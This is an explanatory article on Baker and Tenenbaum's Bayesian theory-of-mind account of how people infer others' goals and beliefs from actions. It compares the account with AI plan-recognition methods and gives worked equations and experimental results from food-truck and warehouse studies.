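# Baker and Tenenbaum's Bayesian theory-of-mind model of human plan recognition

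## Plan recognition in AI and in people

Plan recognition is the task of inferring, from a few observed actions, what an agent is trying to do and how the agent means to do it. People do this all day. A man steps out of his front door, pats his coat pockets and goes back inside, and a neighbour supposes that he is on his way out and has gone back for his keys. From three actions she has inferred his goal, the rest of his plan (find the keys, leave again) and his mistaken belief that he had his keys with him. Goal recognition is a narrower task, in which the observer infers only the top-level goal, in this case that he is going out.

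Chris L. Baker and Joshua B. Tenenbaum, cognitive scientists at MIT, published "Modeling Human Plan Recognition Using Bayesian Theory of Mind" in 2014. It is chapter 7 of *Plan, Activity and Intent Recognition*, edited by Gita Sukthankar, Robert Goldman and three colleagues, and appears in the part called "Modeling Human Cognition". Most of the book is about engineering. The editors list applications including personal assistants, network security, opponents in games, video surveillance and smart homes, most of which involve observing a person. In the editors' summary, Baker and Tenenbaum's human observer runs a model of rational planning backwards, from the actions to the beliefs and desires behind them. AI researchers had by then been writing programs to recognise plans for more than thirty years, and had reached a similar idea in a different way.

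### Matching actions to a library

Plan recognition research drew on both psychology and AI from the start. The history in Mirsky, Keren and Geib's (2026) tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* includes among its first entries the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program, and *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 psychology book. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson subtitled their 1978 paper on the plan recognition problem "an intersection of psychology and artificial intelligence". However, the best-known AI methods that followed were more about logic, probability and search than about people.

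Henry Kautz and James Allen developed a general logical theory of plan recognition in the 1980s, which Kautz (1991) set out at length in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*. The theory starts from a plan library, a prepared list of the plans an agent might follow. Kautz writes the library as a hierarchy of events, in which some events are steps in others and a few, called End events, are not steps in anything else. His small example has four End events: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. A hiker goes to the woods, a hunter gets a gun and goes to the woods, a robber gets a gun and goes to a bank, and someone with a cheque just goes to the bank.

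An observer who learns that someone has got a gun cannot deduce that the person is going hunting, because hunting implies getting a gun but not the reverse. Kautz therefore also assumes that the plan library is complete, so every observed step must belong to some plan in it. The observer can then deduce that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank.

Then the same person goes to the bank. Completeness alone does not identify the plan, since the gun could be for a hunting trip and the bank visit to cash a cheque. So Kautz adds a preference for the smallest set of End events that covers all the observations. A single robbery covers both observations, while hunting and cashing a cheque are two separate plans, so the program infers a robbery. If robbery is ruled out, it infers hunting and cashing a cheque instead. When several sets tie for smallest, it infers only what they have in common.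 Goldman, Geib and Miller, in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, describe the approach as turning plan recognition into a graph-covering problem.

Some earlier programs reversed the rules, so that an action "may" indicate any plan containing it. Kautz objected that this produced huge numbers of candidate plans and left the decision about when to stop outside the theory. His own version was clearer because every conclusion follows by deduction from explicit assumptions.

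However, the method requires the observer to know every way of reaching every goal, and the agent to carry out correct plans. Kautz accepted that this confined it to stereotyped behaviour. If the program could chain actions into new plans, it would have infinitely many to search through, and he preferred to wait until someone could control that search. Such a program would have trouble with the man at the door unless its plan library covered forgotten keys.

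### Weighing plans by their probability

The preference for few plans is also unreliable. Suppose, in Kautz's example, that on a given day one person in a hundred in a town goes hunting, one in ten cashes a cheque and one in a million robs a bank. If hunting and cheque-cashing are independent, one person in a thousand does both. Someone who gets a gun and then visits the bank is therefore about a thousand times more likely to be cashing a cheque before going hunting than to be robbing the bank. The smallest-cover rule still selects robbery, because it explains both actions with one plan.

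Kautz said that a major strength of the probabilistic approach is that it can represent some plans as more likely than others before any evidence comes in. His reservation was that a logical language can describe infinitely many plans, and nobody had a good way to assign probabilities to them.

Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman took the probabilistic road all the same, from the late 1980s, and treated plan recognition as an application of Bayes' rule:

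P(plan | actions) = P(actions | plan) × P(plan) / P(actions)

P(plan) is the prior, the probability of the plan before the observer has seen any actions. P(actions | plan) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that plan would act as observed. The observer wants to know the posterior, P(plan | actions), which is the probability of the plan given the observed actions. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by P(actions) so that the probabilities of all the candidate plans add up to one.

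Goldman and his fellow editors of the 2014 volume illustrate what the prior adds with the example of a person heading for an airport. Air travel and a terrorist attack would each explain the trip with a single top-level plan, so counting plans cannot distinguish them, but air travel has a far higher prior probability. The Bayesian version still tends to favor fewer plans, as Kautz and Allen do. Two unrelated plans usually have a lower joint probability than one, because the observer multiplies two small numbers, so the simpler explanation wins when the plans are about equally common. However, a very rare plan no longer wins just because it explains the actions alone.

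Somebody still had to write the library, though, and now had to supply the priors as well.

### Replacing the library with a planner

A planner is a program that takes a description of the world, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a planner. The observer needs to know what each action requires and changes, which goals the agent might have, and what the agent has done so far. A goal counts as an explanation if some optimal plan for reaching it includes the observed actions. More exactly, one sequence of actions must be optimal both for the goal alone and for the goal with the observations added as extra goals. The planner constructs plans as needed, so nobody has to list them in advance.

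Recognition with a planner can express everything that the older method, recognition with a plan library, could. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016), written in 2009, showed how to translate a plan library into an ordinary planning problem, which makes recognition with a library a special case of recognition with a planner.

The 2009 test is strict, because it takes the agent to be perfectly efficient. A woman who makes one needless turn on her way to the station has departed from every optimal route there, and the station drops off the list of her possible goals. The following year Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, made the test a matter of degree. For each possible goal G they run the planner twice. One run finds the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and complies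 with the observations O. The other finds the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without complying with them. The likelihood depends on the difference between the two:

Δ = cost(G, complying with O) − cost(G, not complying with O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

The positive number β sets how strongly the agent favours lower-cost plans. Let β be 1. If reaching G without the observed actions would cost two units more than reaching it with them, Δ is −2 and the likelihood is about 0.88. If the observed actions make no difference to the cost, the likelihood is 0.5. If they are a detour that adds two units, it is about 0.12, so the goal becomes less likely but is not ruled out. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the priors over goals. Ten candidate goals take twenty planner runs, and any standard planner works without modification.

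The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the agent and the observer know everything about the starting situation. The second assumption leads to a wrong reading of the man at the door. If he had known where his keys were, the most efficient way to go out would have been to pick them up first. Stepping outside and coming back takes extra effort, so under the formula, his return is evidence against the hypothesis that he is going out and for goals that the excursion serves efficiently, such as having a look at the weather. The neighbour's explanation depends on the man having had a false belief, which a recogniser cannot represent if it assumes that the agent knows everything. Later recognisers built on planners do allow for incomplete information, but they need more computation.

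### The principle of rational action

The neighbour used what psychologists call theory of mind. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, a 2011 paper closely related to the chapter, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum define it as the human capacity to reason about agents' mental states, such as their beliefs and desires. Attributing beliefs and desires explains very little on its own. The man might have gone back inside because he wanted to be rained on and believed that his hall was leaking. To rule out such explanations, or at least weigh them against others, an observer needs some expectation about how beliefs and desires lead to action.

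The usual candidate is the principle of rational action, the expectation that agents will do what makes sense given what they want and believe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his "intentional stance" on this principle. To predict something's behaviour from this stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and then what it ought to do given them.

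The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra argued that infants start with a simpler "teleological stance", which relates an action to a goal and to the physical obstacles in the way, without involving mental states. In a 1995 experiment by them and their colleagues, twelve-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger one, repeated until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at a new, straight approach, and longer looking is the standard sign of surprise in such studies. With the barrier gone, the jump was no longer a sensible way to reach the larger circle.

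Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned the principle into a computational model. Observers expect agents to "plan approximately rationally to achieve their goals", given what the agents believe, and infer the mental states behind an action by applying Bayes' rule to that expectation. They called this inverse planning. An earlier paper by the same three, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, likewise assumes only that agents tend to act rationally within the constraints of their environment. Because observers expect only approximate rationality, they can see someone take a needless turn and still infer the right goal.

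### Where the two lines meet

By 2010, a psychological theory and an AI method had nearly the same structure. In both, a model of planning provides the probability of the actions given the goal, and Bayes' rule converts that into a probability of the goal given the actions. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) describes AI recognisers of this type in a way that would also fit the psychologists' models. It describes them as relying on the principle of rationality and generating plans to match the observations, whereas older programs looked plans up.

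Ramírez and Geffner wanted to infer the agent's goal efficiently, whereas Baker and his colleagues wanted to reproduce what a human observer would conclude, including how confident the observer would be. The observer in the 2014 chapter infers beliefs as well as desires, which requires modeling an agent that plans while unsure of the state of the world.

The psychologists borrowed from AI to do this. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), a later paper from the same group, describes their model as inverting AI approaches to rational planning and state estimation. A planning model gives the actions that follow from a set of beliefs and desires. State estimation gives the beliefs that an agent ought to hold after seeing what it has seen. An observer can use both to ask which combination of desires,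 beliefs and things seen would have led a man to walk out of his door and straight back in.

The applications listed by the volume's editors show what AI stood to gain in return. A household assistant that assumed its owner knew where everything was would misread his actions whenever he looked in the wrong drawer. People seldom make that mistake about each other, so explaining how they avoid it would help anyone building such a system. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013), working in a computer science department, also sought to connect AI with psychology. They built a model of intention recognition, tested it against people's judgments of the same sequences of actions, and reported a close match, which they took as a sign of how much recognising intentions depends on being able to generate plans.

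A program can match people's judgments closely and still be wrong about the agent, because human observers can share a mistake and a program that copied them would repeat it. A security system has to identify an intruder's actual goal, so agreement with a typical onlooker is only indirect evidence of its quality. Human judgments are a better guide for a system that has to predict how people will interpret one another or the system itself.

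AI researchers were slow to adopt this approach. Six years after the chapter appeared, *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents*, a 2020 paper on goal recognition in teams, described computational models of theory of mind, including Baker's, as promising for modelling human judgments, but said that nobody had yet applied them to complex goal recognition.

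## The model: inferring beliefs and desires from actions

The first inverse-planning model inferred only goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled small circles that moved through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Each step carried a penalty of 1 if straight or √2 if diagonal until the agent reached its goal, so a rational agent took the shortest path. They used a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, their likely results, and their penalties or rewards. The agent in an MDP always knows the current state, so the observer could assume that the agent's beliefs matched reality. Baker and colleagues called this a limiting case of a fuller theory in which beliefs depend on what the agent can see.

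Their 2011 paper gives equations for the fuller theory, in which an observer infers beliefs and desires together, as in the 2014 chapter. The scene is a university campus at lunchtime. Three food trucks visit, Korean (K), Lebanese (L) and Mexican (M), but there are only two parking spots. A hungry student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck nearby. A building blocks his view of the far spot, which may hold either of the other trucks or be empty. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and walks back to the Korean one. He was probably hoping for the Mexican truck, which is in neither spot.

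### How the student acts

The state of the world consists of the student's position on a grid, x, and the arrangement of trucks in the parking spots, y. The student knows x but may be unsure of y, so his belief state b assigns a probability b(y) to each possible arrangement. His uncertainty makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent must plan using its beliefs about the state and what it observes along the way.

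His belief changes as he walks:

b_t(y) ∝ P(o_t | x_t, y) × b_{t−1}(y)

Here b_{t−1}(y) is the probability the student gave arrangement y of the trucks before his latest observation, o_t is what he sees at time t, and P(o_t | x_t, y) is the probability of seeing that from position x_t if the arrangement were y. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Following Bayes' rule, he multiplies the two probabilities for each arrangement, then rescales the results to add up to one. He can see in every direction until a building blocks his view. If he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, the probability of every arrangement with something else in that spot drops to zero. Baker and colleagues also include a small probability, ν, that he fails to notice what is in view and his belief stays the same.

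His desires take the form of a reward function, R(x, y, a), which gives the positive or negative reward for taking action a at position x under arrangement y. He can step in four directions, stay where he is, or eat. Every action subtracts 1 from his total reward. Eating at a truck also adds a reward, which is larger the more he likes that truck. After he has eaten, his total no longer changes.

A POMDP solver, a program that plans under this kind of uncertainty, combines the belief and the reward function into a value for each action. Leaving out his position for brevity, the standard equation is:

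Q(b, a) = r(b, a) + Σ_o P(o | b, a) × V(b_o)

Q(b, a) is the value of action a to a student with belief b. The first term, r(b, a), is the reward he expects immediately, which is negative for a step. The second term covers later rewards, with Σ_o summing over every observation o that might follow the action. P(o | b, a) is the probability of that observation, b_o is the belief he would then hold, and V(b_o) is the value of acting as well as possible from then on.

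A step towards the hidden spot gives the student no immediate reward and lowers his utility by 1. It can still have the highest value, because what he sees there may let him choose a better lunch. He therefore explores whenever the expected benefit of the information outweighs the effort of walking, and the model needs no separate rule for curiosity.

The last step turns values into probabilities by softmax choice:

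P(a | b) = exp(βQ(b, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ(b, a′))

Here exp(z) means e^z, and a′ runs over all available actions. As in Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula, β sets how reliably he picks the best action. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and when β is very large he almost always takes the highest-value action. With only two options, softmax choice follows the same curve as that formula. The probability of choosing the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−βD)), where D is its value minus the second's.

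### How the observer reasons backwards

The observer looks down on the whole campus, so she knows the arrangement y and sees the student's path. She does not know what he believed at the start or which truck he likes. Each combination of a starting belief b₀ and a reward function r is one hypothesis, and she compares them by Bayes' rule:

P(b₀, r | x_{1:T}, y) ∝ P(x_{1:T} | b₀, r, y) × P(b₀, r)

Here x_{1:T} is the student's positions from time 1 to time T, and P(b₀, r) is the prior probability of the initial belief b₀ and desires r together. To get the likelihood, P(x_{1:T} | b₀, r, y), the observer imagines a student with that belief and those desires. She calculates the probability of each step he takes, updating his belief after each one with what he could now see, and multiplies these probabilities together. The posterior is joint, meaning that it gives a probability to each combination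 of belief and desires. Summing over the beliefs gives the probabilities of the desires alone.

Baker and colleagues write the posterior for the belief at any time t as P(b_t, r | x_{1:T}, y), where T can be later than t. Later steps can therefore change the observer's conclusion about an earlier belief. In their experiment, people saw where the student ended up and then judged what he had expected to find before he set off.

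The observer has to infer belief and desire together because a strong desire can explain the same action as a confident belief. In another example from the 2011 paper, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that even a slim chance was worth the walk. The second explanation is more plausible if he turns up at midnight on Saturday than at noon on Tuesday. If he is carrying a book due back the next day, he probably knows the library is closed and has come to use the drop box.

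### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. The far spot holds either the Mexican or the Lebanese truck. A student who loves M values M at 10, K at 6 and L at 2, and a student who loves K values K at 10, M at 6 and L at 2. The model subtracts 1 from the truck's value for going straight to K, 3 for eating at the far spot, and 5 for looking there and coming back to K. The student gives M either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of being at the far spot, and β is 1.

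The M-lover who gives M a 0.9 chance gets 10 − 3 = 7 if he looks and M is there. If L is there, returning to K gives him 6 − 5 = 1, which is better than the 2 − 3 = −1 he would get from eating L. Going to look is therefore worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, while going straight to K is worth 6 − 1 = 5. The difference is 1.4, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)) is 0.802. The other rows are calculated the same way, and the last column assumes that all four hypotheses start out equally probable.

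| Loves | Chance he gives M | Value of looking | Value of K at once | Probability of looking | Posterior after he goes to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.9 | 6.4 | 5 | 0.802 | 0.92 |
| M | 0.1 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.032 | 0.04 |
| K | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| K | 0.1 | 5 | 9 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

So after seeing one choice, the observer assigns a probability of 0.92 to "loves M and expects it". This probability depends on β. At β = 0.5, the observer would allow for more careless choices and assign 0.63 after the same trip.

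If the student instead goes straight to K, the observer learns much less. The probability of "Loves M and expects it" falls to 0.06, but the other three hypotheses end up at about 0.31 each. A K-lover has no reason to check the far spot, whatever he believes is there, so his walk to K provides no evidence about that belief.

The example also omits students who love the Lebanese truck. Suppose the observer adds students who value L, K and M at 10, 6 and 2, again with either belief. When the student goes to look, "loves L and expects it" and "loves M and expects it" each have a probability of 0.47. The student then finds L and turns back to K. A student who loves L would do that with probability 0.002, and one who loves M with probability 0.88, so seeing the student reject L raises the probability of "loves M and expected it" to 0.91.

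An observer who assumed that the student already knew where the trucks were, as in the 2009 model, could not tell from this trip whether the student preferred K or M. With L at the far spot, a fully informed K-lover or M-lover would make the trip with a probability of 0.018, so it would look like a mistake in either case.

Harold's problem also arises if the observer allows for stronger desires. A student who values M at 60 but gives it only a 0.1 chance goes to look with probability 0.83, slightly more than the M-lover in the first row. The observer cannot tell the two students apart from the trip alone, so she has to rely on her priors about how much anyone could want a particular lunch.

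### What the observer recovers

The observer infers the student's belief and reward function, which together imply his plan to go round the building, eat at the Mexican truck if it is there, and otherwise return to the Korean one. The plan includes what he would have done if he had found the Mexican truck, even though the observer never saw that happen. The observer can also apply the reward function to other days, and expect the student to go straight to the Mexican truck if it parks in the near spot tomorrow. A plan library would need an entry for looking behind the building and coming back, and more entries for other layouts.

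In his 2012 thesis, Baker contrasts this with earlier probabilistic recognisers, whose designers either set the probabilities of actions for each goal by hand or estimated them from recorded behaviour. He argues that without a planning model, these programs were weak at explaining purposeful behaviour in new situations. However, using his model requires someone to specify what the agent can see. If the student had heard from a friend where the trucks were, the model would update his belief at the wrong moment.

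### Goal recognition over POMDPs

In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, published the same year (2011), the AI researchers Ramírez and Geffner used POMDPs to extend their planner-based method to agents with incomplete information. They used the softmax rule from the 2009 inverse-planning paper. In their main example, a man wants item A, item B or both. He believes A has a 0.6 chance of being in drawer 1 and a 0.4 chance of being in drawer 2, while B has chances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 of being in drawers 1, 2 and 3. When he looks in the right drawer, he overlooks the item one time in five. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then 2, then 1 again.

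Opening drawer 1 first makes sense for someone looking for A. If he doesn't see it there, Bayes' rule reduces his probability for drawer 1 from 0.6 to 0.23, so he tries drawer 2. If he doesn't see it there either, his probability for drawer 1 returns to 0.6, making it worth checking again. Someone looking for B who hadn't seen it in the first two drawers would do better to try drawer 3. Ramírez and Geffner's program raises the probability of "wants A" from a prior of 0.4 to a posterior of 0.53, and lowers "wants B" from 0.4 to 0.31 and "wants both" from 0.2 to 0.16.

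The observer in their method may also miss some of the agent's actions. For each goal, the program simulates many complete runs of an agent pursuing it, and estimates the likelihood as the share of runs that contain the observed actions in the same order. They tested the program on simulated agents in an office, a kitchen and the drawer scene. Accuracy in classifying candidate goals as correct or incorrect ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 with 30% of the actions visible, and from 0.96 to 1.00 with 70% visible. The test could not measure how well the program interprets someone with a different model of the world, since the simulated agents acted on the same POMDP that the program used to interpret them.

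The main difference from Baker and colleagues' model is that Ramírez and Geffner assume the observer knows everything in the agent's POMDP, including the agent's starting belief, except the goal. Their program could interpret the actions of the man at the door, who went back for his keys, only if its input specified that he initially thought they were in his pocket. Baker and colleagues' observer infers the starting belief but needs to see the whole path. Ramírez and Geffner described, but did not test, an extension that would put a prior on several possible starting beliefs and compute a posterior over pairs of goal and belief. This extension would give the two methods almost the same structure.

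### Adding subgoals

We would naturally say that the student had two goals in turn, first to find out what was behind the building and then, disappointed, to get back to the Korean truck. The 2011 model can produce and interpret this behaviour, but it has no explicit subgoals and does not divide the path into a part for each. Baker and colleagues named adding subgoals as an important direction for future work. The lack of subgoals hardly matters for a lunchtime walk, but an assistant helping with a job that has many parts needs to know which part the person is working on and what remains.

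One variant of the 2009 model allowed a subgoal on the way to the final goal. An observer can explain any crooked path by assuming enough subgoals, so the variant gave more complicated goals a lower prior probability. One detour on the way home from work may not indicate a subgoal, but someone who passes the same shop from several starting points probably intends to go there.

Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, extended this to whole sequences of subgoals, learned from several paths. In their warehouse task, each job has a destination and one or more item lists, and on each delivery a worker collects the items on one list. A worker may also pick up extra items that lie on the way, so passing an item doesn't prove that it was on the list. The likelihood of a path s, given a sequence of subgoals g, is:

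P(s | g) = Π_m Π_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, g_m)

Here g_m is the mth subgoal, and t runs over the steps between reaching the previous subgoal and reaching g_m. P(s_{t+1} | s_t, g_m) is the softmax probability that a worker heading for g_m moves from their position at time t to their position at time t+1. Π means multiplying these probabilities. If the path misses a subgoal or reaches the subgoals in the wrong order, the likelihood is zero.

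The observer doesn't know how many lists a job has, so the model uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of lists but favours reusing existing ones. When the model assigns one of N paths to a list, the prior probability of a list that already accounts for n of the other paths is n / (N − 1 + α), and the probability of a new list is α / (N − 1 + α). People in the experiment saw eight paths for each job, and Nakahashi and colleagues set α at 0.015. If seven paths share a list, then before the model considers the eighth path itself, that path is about 470 times more likely to share the list than to need a new one.

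Baker and Tenenbaum asked 29 people how many lists each of 22 jobs had, and which items were on them. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.973 with people's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For a version that interpreted each path separately, the correlation was 0.644. In one job, every path included a detour to item 5, though no path included item 5 alone. People and the full model inferred a single list containing only item 5, while the simpler models inferred more lists than necessary. In a simulation of a helper fetching items for a worker, a helper using the full model did almost as well after observing only a few paths as one that knew the true lists.

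Nakahashi and colleagues acknowledged that their prior ignores efficiency, although people with several ways to do a job tend to choose the easier ones. Their model also again assumes that the agent is fully informed. If a worker walked to the wrong shelf because he misremembered where item 5 was, the model would have to treat the trip as carelessness or as a sign that he wanted something else. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) includes beliefs as well as plans. Its model of a human observer jointly infers the goals, beliefs and plans that explain an agent's actions, and uses them to evaluate statements about what the agent believes.

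## How closely the model matches human judgments

The 2014 chapter compares the model with human judgments. The experiments and scores below come from the 2011 paper and the 2017 article, and may not be the ones in the chapter.

### The food-truck experiment

In 2011 Baker and colleagues showed short animations of the hungry student to 17 people from an MIT volunteer pool, and excluded one man who did not understand the instructions. The 78 scenes varied the student's starting point, his path, the shape of the building and whether one or two trucks had come to campus. Some scenes stopped when he could first see the far spot, and others ran until he had eaten. Shading marked the area he could not see. Each scene gave the student a new name and colour so that viewers would not apply what they had learned about one student to the next.

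After each scene, people rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each of the three trucks. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Baker and colleagues averaged the ratings across the 16 people and correlated them with the model's averages, which weight each hypothesis about the student by its posterior probability.

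Many participants seemed confused by the scenes that stopped midway, so the analysis covers only the 54 that ran to the end. The correlation between the model's judgments and participants' judgments was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs.

These scores mean little unless simpler models do worse. One simpler model, TrueBel, assumes that the student knows where every truck is. Its correlations with human judgments were 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs. Another, NoObs, assumes that his initial belief never changes, whatever he sees. Its correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs.

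The models differ when the student finds the Lebanese truck and turns back to the Korean one. People concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find it. TrueBel can explain the trip only as a mistake. NoObs can explain why he set out but not why he turned back, since in that model seeing the Lebanese truck does not change his belief. If he goes straight to the Korean truck, both alternative models can explain it by a preference for Korean food.

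Baker and colleagues say the model matches people's judgments about beliefs less closely because actions reveal beliefs only indirectly. Reaching for a glass shows that someone wants a drink, but no movement shows as plainly what she thinks is in it. Children also infer goals earlier, at five months, and reason robustly about beliefs only at about four years. Some paths, such as a walk straight to the Korean truck, also give almost no evidence about the walker's beliefs. People still had to give a rating in these cases, and the model's answer depends on its prior, which may differ from theirs.

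In five of the 78 scenes, the student's path was irrational under the model because he took a long way around the building when a shorter one would have been better, whatever he wanted or believed. These scenes produced most of the largest mismatches between the model's predictions and people's ratings.

### A new analysis and more rivals

The first experiment in Baker and colleagues' 2017 article has the same 78 scenes and mix of participants as the 2011 study, with one man excluded in both, so it appears to be a new analysis of the 2011 data and not a replication. This time they kept the scenes that stopped midway and dropped the five that made no sense, leaving 73. To guard against overfitting, in which a model scores well only because its settings suit one particular set of data, they split the scenes at random 100,000 times, tuned each model on one part and scored it on the other.

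The later comparison included TrueBel again, renamed TrueBelief, and two new alternative models. NoCost assumes that walking takes no effort. Under that assumption, a student might look behind the building even if he expects to find nothing, so his trip is only weak evidence of what he believed. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and uses ten adjustable weights to convert the student's movements towards or away from each truck directly into ratings.

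The table gives the median correlations with people's average ratings. The last column is for a second experiment, in which people inferred where food carts were.

| Model | What it leaves out | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | – | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | Beliefs that differ from reality | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | The effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
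| MotionHeuristic | All mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

MotionHeuristic predicts people's belief ratings as well as BToM does, so those ratings alone are poor evidence that people reason about minds. Baker and colleagues respond that the heuristic's predictions fall mostly into two tight clusters, while people's ratings vary within each cluster. A model can correlate highly with people's ratings even if its predictions span too narrow a range. The better argument for BToM is that a single model fits both belief and desire ratings, whereas MotionHeuristic was the worst of the four models at predicting desires.

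The model's desire score also comes almost entirely from distinguishing seven types of scene very well. Baker and colleagues sorted the 73 scenes into these types by how many trucks were present and what the student did. People's desire ratings hardly varied within a type, and after controlling for type, the correlation between the model's desire predictions for individual scenes and people's ratings was only 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. For beliefs, the corresponding correlation was 0.28. People's judgments of what the student had expected shifted with the layout, and the model captured part of that shift.

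### Inferring what someone else saw

In the second experiment, participants had to infer facts about the world from an agent's behaviour. The agent was looking for lunch among three carts, Afghani (A), Burmese (B) and Colombian (C). The carts stood to the north, west and east, but participants could not see which was where. They knew that the agent liked A best and C least, that A and B might be closed, and that the agent would search until it found the best open cart.

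In one scene, the agent sees the north spot, walks on until it can see the west spot, then returns north to eat. The north cart must be B, because the agent would have stopped immediately at an open A, would not have returned to a closed one, and would have checked the east spot before settling for C. The west cart must be a closed A, because if it were C, the agent would have gone on to look for A in the east. That leaves C in the east. People overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and the model also gives it the highest probability. On a longer path with several reversals, more than one arrangement of open and closed carts could explain the agent's behaviour. People were less certain there, and the model's probabilities were also more spread out.

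Baker and colleagues had 176 people recruited online rate six possible arrangements for each of 19 paths. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with people's average ratings. This is probably the most impressive result in the article, because Baker and colleagues had not developed the model for this kind of inference and only had to refit the softmax parameter β. MotionHeuristic needed 48 new weights, and its correlation was only 0.61.

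### From matching judgments to matching minds

Close fits like these support a claim about what people compute, namely that their ratings roughly match the result of weighing combinations of beliefs and desires by Bayes' rule. The fits don't show that people follow the program's steps, which include updating the probability of every combination after every move.

Baker and colleagues, following the vision scientist David Marr, distinguish the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses to solve it. They suggest an easier procedure for the food-truck scenes than the full calculation. An observer could first assume that the student has no idea what is behind the building, use his whole path to infer what he likes, and then infer what he must have expected at the start. It would be hard to distinguish this procedure from the full calculation using ratings made at the end of a scene.

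Averaging the judgments makes it even harder to tell what each viewer thinks. For example, seven viewers in ten might be certain that the student expected the Mexican truck, and the other three certain that he expected the Lebanese one. Their average would match a model that assigns the two possibilities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, even though none of the viewers has any doubt.

The scenes may also suit the model because they are simple. The student has three possible foods to want, is unsure about only one hidden spot, and can only walk and eat. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan well when moving through space towards food, and expect others to do the same. They also point out that observers might expect rationality even where people don't show it. The model describes what observers expect of others, so evidence against it has to come from observers, not from experiments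 in which people fail to maximise their own utility.

### A preference for predictable plans

Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, studied how people infer goals in tasks with many possible plans for each goal. In their introductory example, a robot must assemble a key from three parts, each available in several copies, to open either an orange door or a green one. The robot could have collected the orange parts by a shorter route than the one it is taking, so a strict inverse planner infers that its goal is the green door. Nakahashi and Yamada expected that people would often answer orange, because they consider only a few easily predicted plans and miss the shorter route.

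Both of their models add up the plans p that would achieve a goal g, but they treat the observed actions a differently:

Full inverse planning: P(a | g) ∝ Σ_p P(a | p) × P(p | g)

Plan predictability: P(a | g) ∝ Σ_p P(p | a) × P(p | g)

In the full model, P(a | p) is the probability that an agent following plan p would take the observed actions. The other model replaces it with P(p | a), the probability that the observer would predict plan p from those actions. This probability is higher for plans that have less walking left, so an inefficient start counts less against a plan. Nakahashi and Yamada intend the formula to describe a bias in the observer. It would be a strange account of how agents behave, since it makes the plan depend on the actions.

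Nakahashi and Yamada compared two models, full inverse planning and plan predictability, with the judgments of 47 adults in Japan. In each of nine tasks, people saw part of the path of an agent collecting coloured shapes to build a product, and rated four candidate products on a seven-point scale. The correlation with the average ratings was 0.765 for full inverse planning and 0.916 for plan predictability. The researchers had designed the tasks so that the two models would favour different products, so 0.765 is not a typical score for inverse planning.

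Across tasks, full inverse planning matched people's ratings less well when the agent still had more kinds of parts to collect (the correlation between the number of kinds and the model's fit was −0.71). Plan predictability showed no such decline. One would expect this if people stop considering every plan once there are too many.

The average ratings also hide differences between participants. Full inverse planning correlated at 0.765 with the average ratings, but its correlation with individual participants' ratings averaged only 0.513. Adjusting the strength of the predictability bias for each participant raised the average individual correlation to 0.738. A few participants matched full inverse planning better, so some people may come close to the strict calculation on tasks of this size.

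### Recognising an inefficient robot arm

Treger and Kaminka, in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, examined response times, which reveal more about mental processes than ratings do. Their data came from an experiment by Inbal Berkovitz and Avi Parush, in which 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two goals and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which. Each person saw 14 trajectories, seven to each goal, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

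For each of the two goals, people tended to respond fastest to the path that stayed farthest from the other goal. One of these paths was straight, but the other was as inefficient as any in the experiment, whereas straight paths should be the easiest to recognise if observers expect efficient movement. People were slowest when a path initially overlapped with a path to the other goal, even though they saw only one path at a time.

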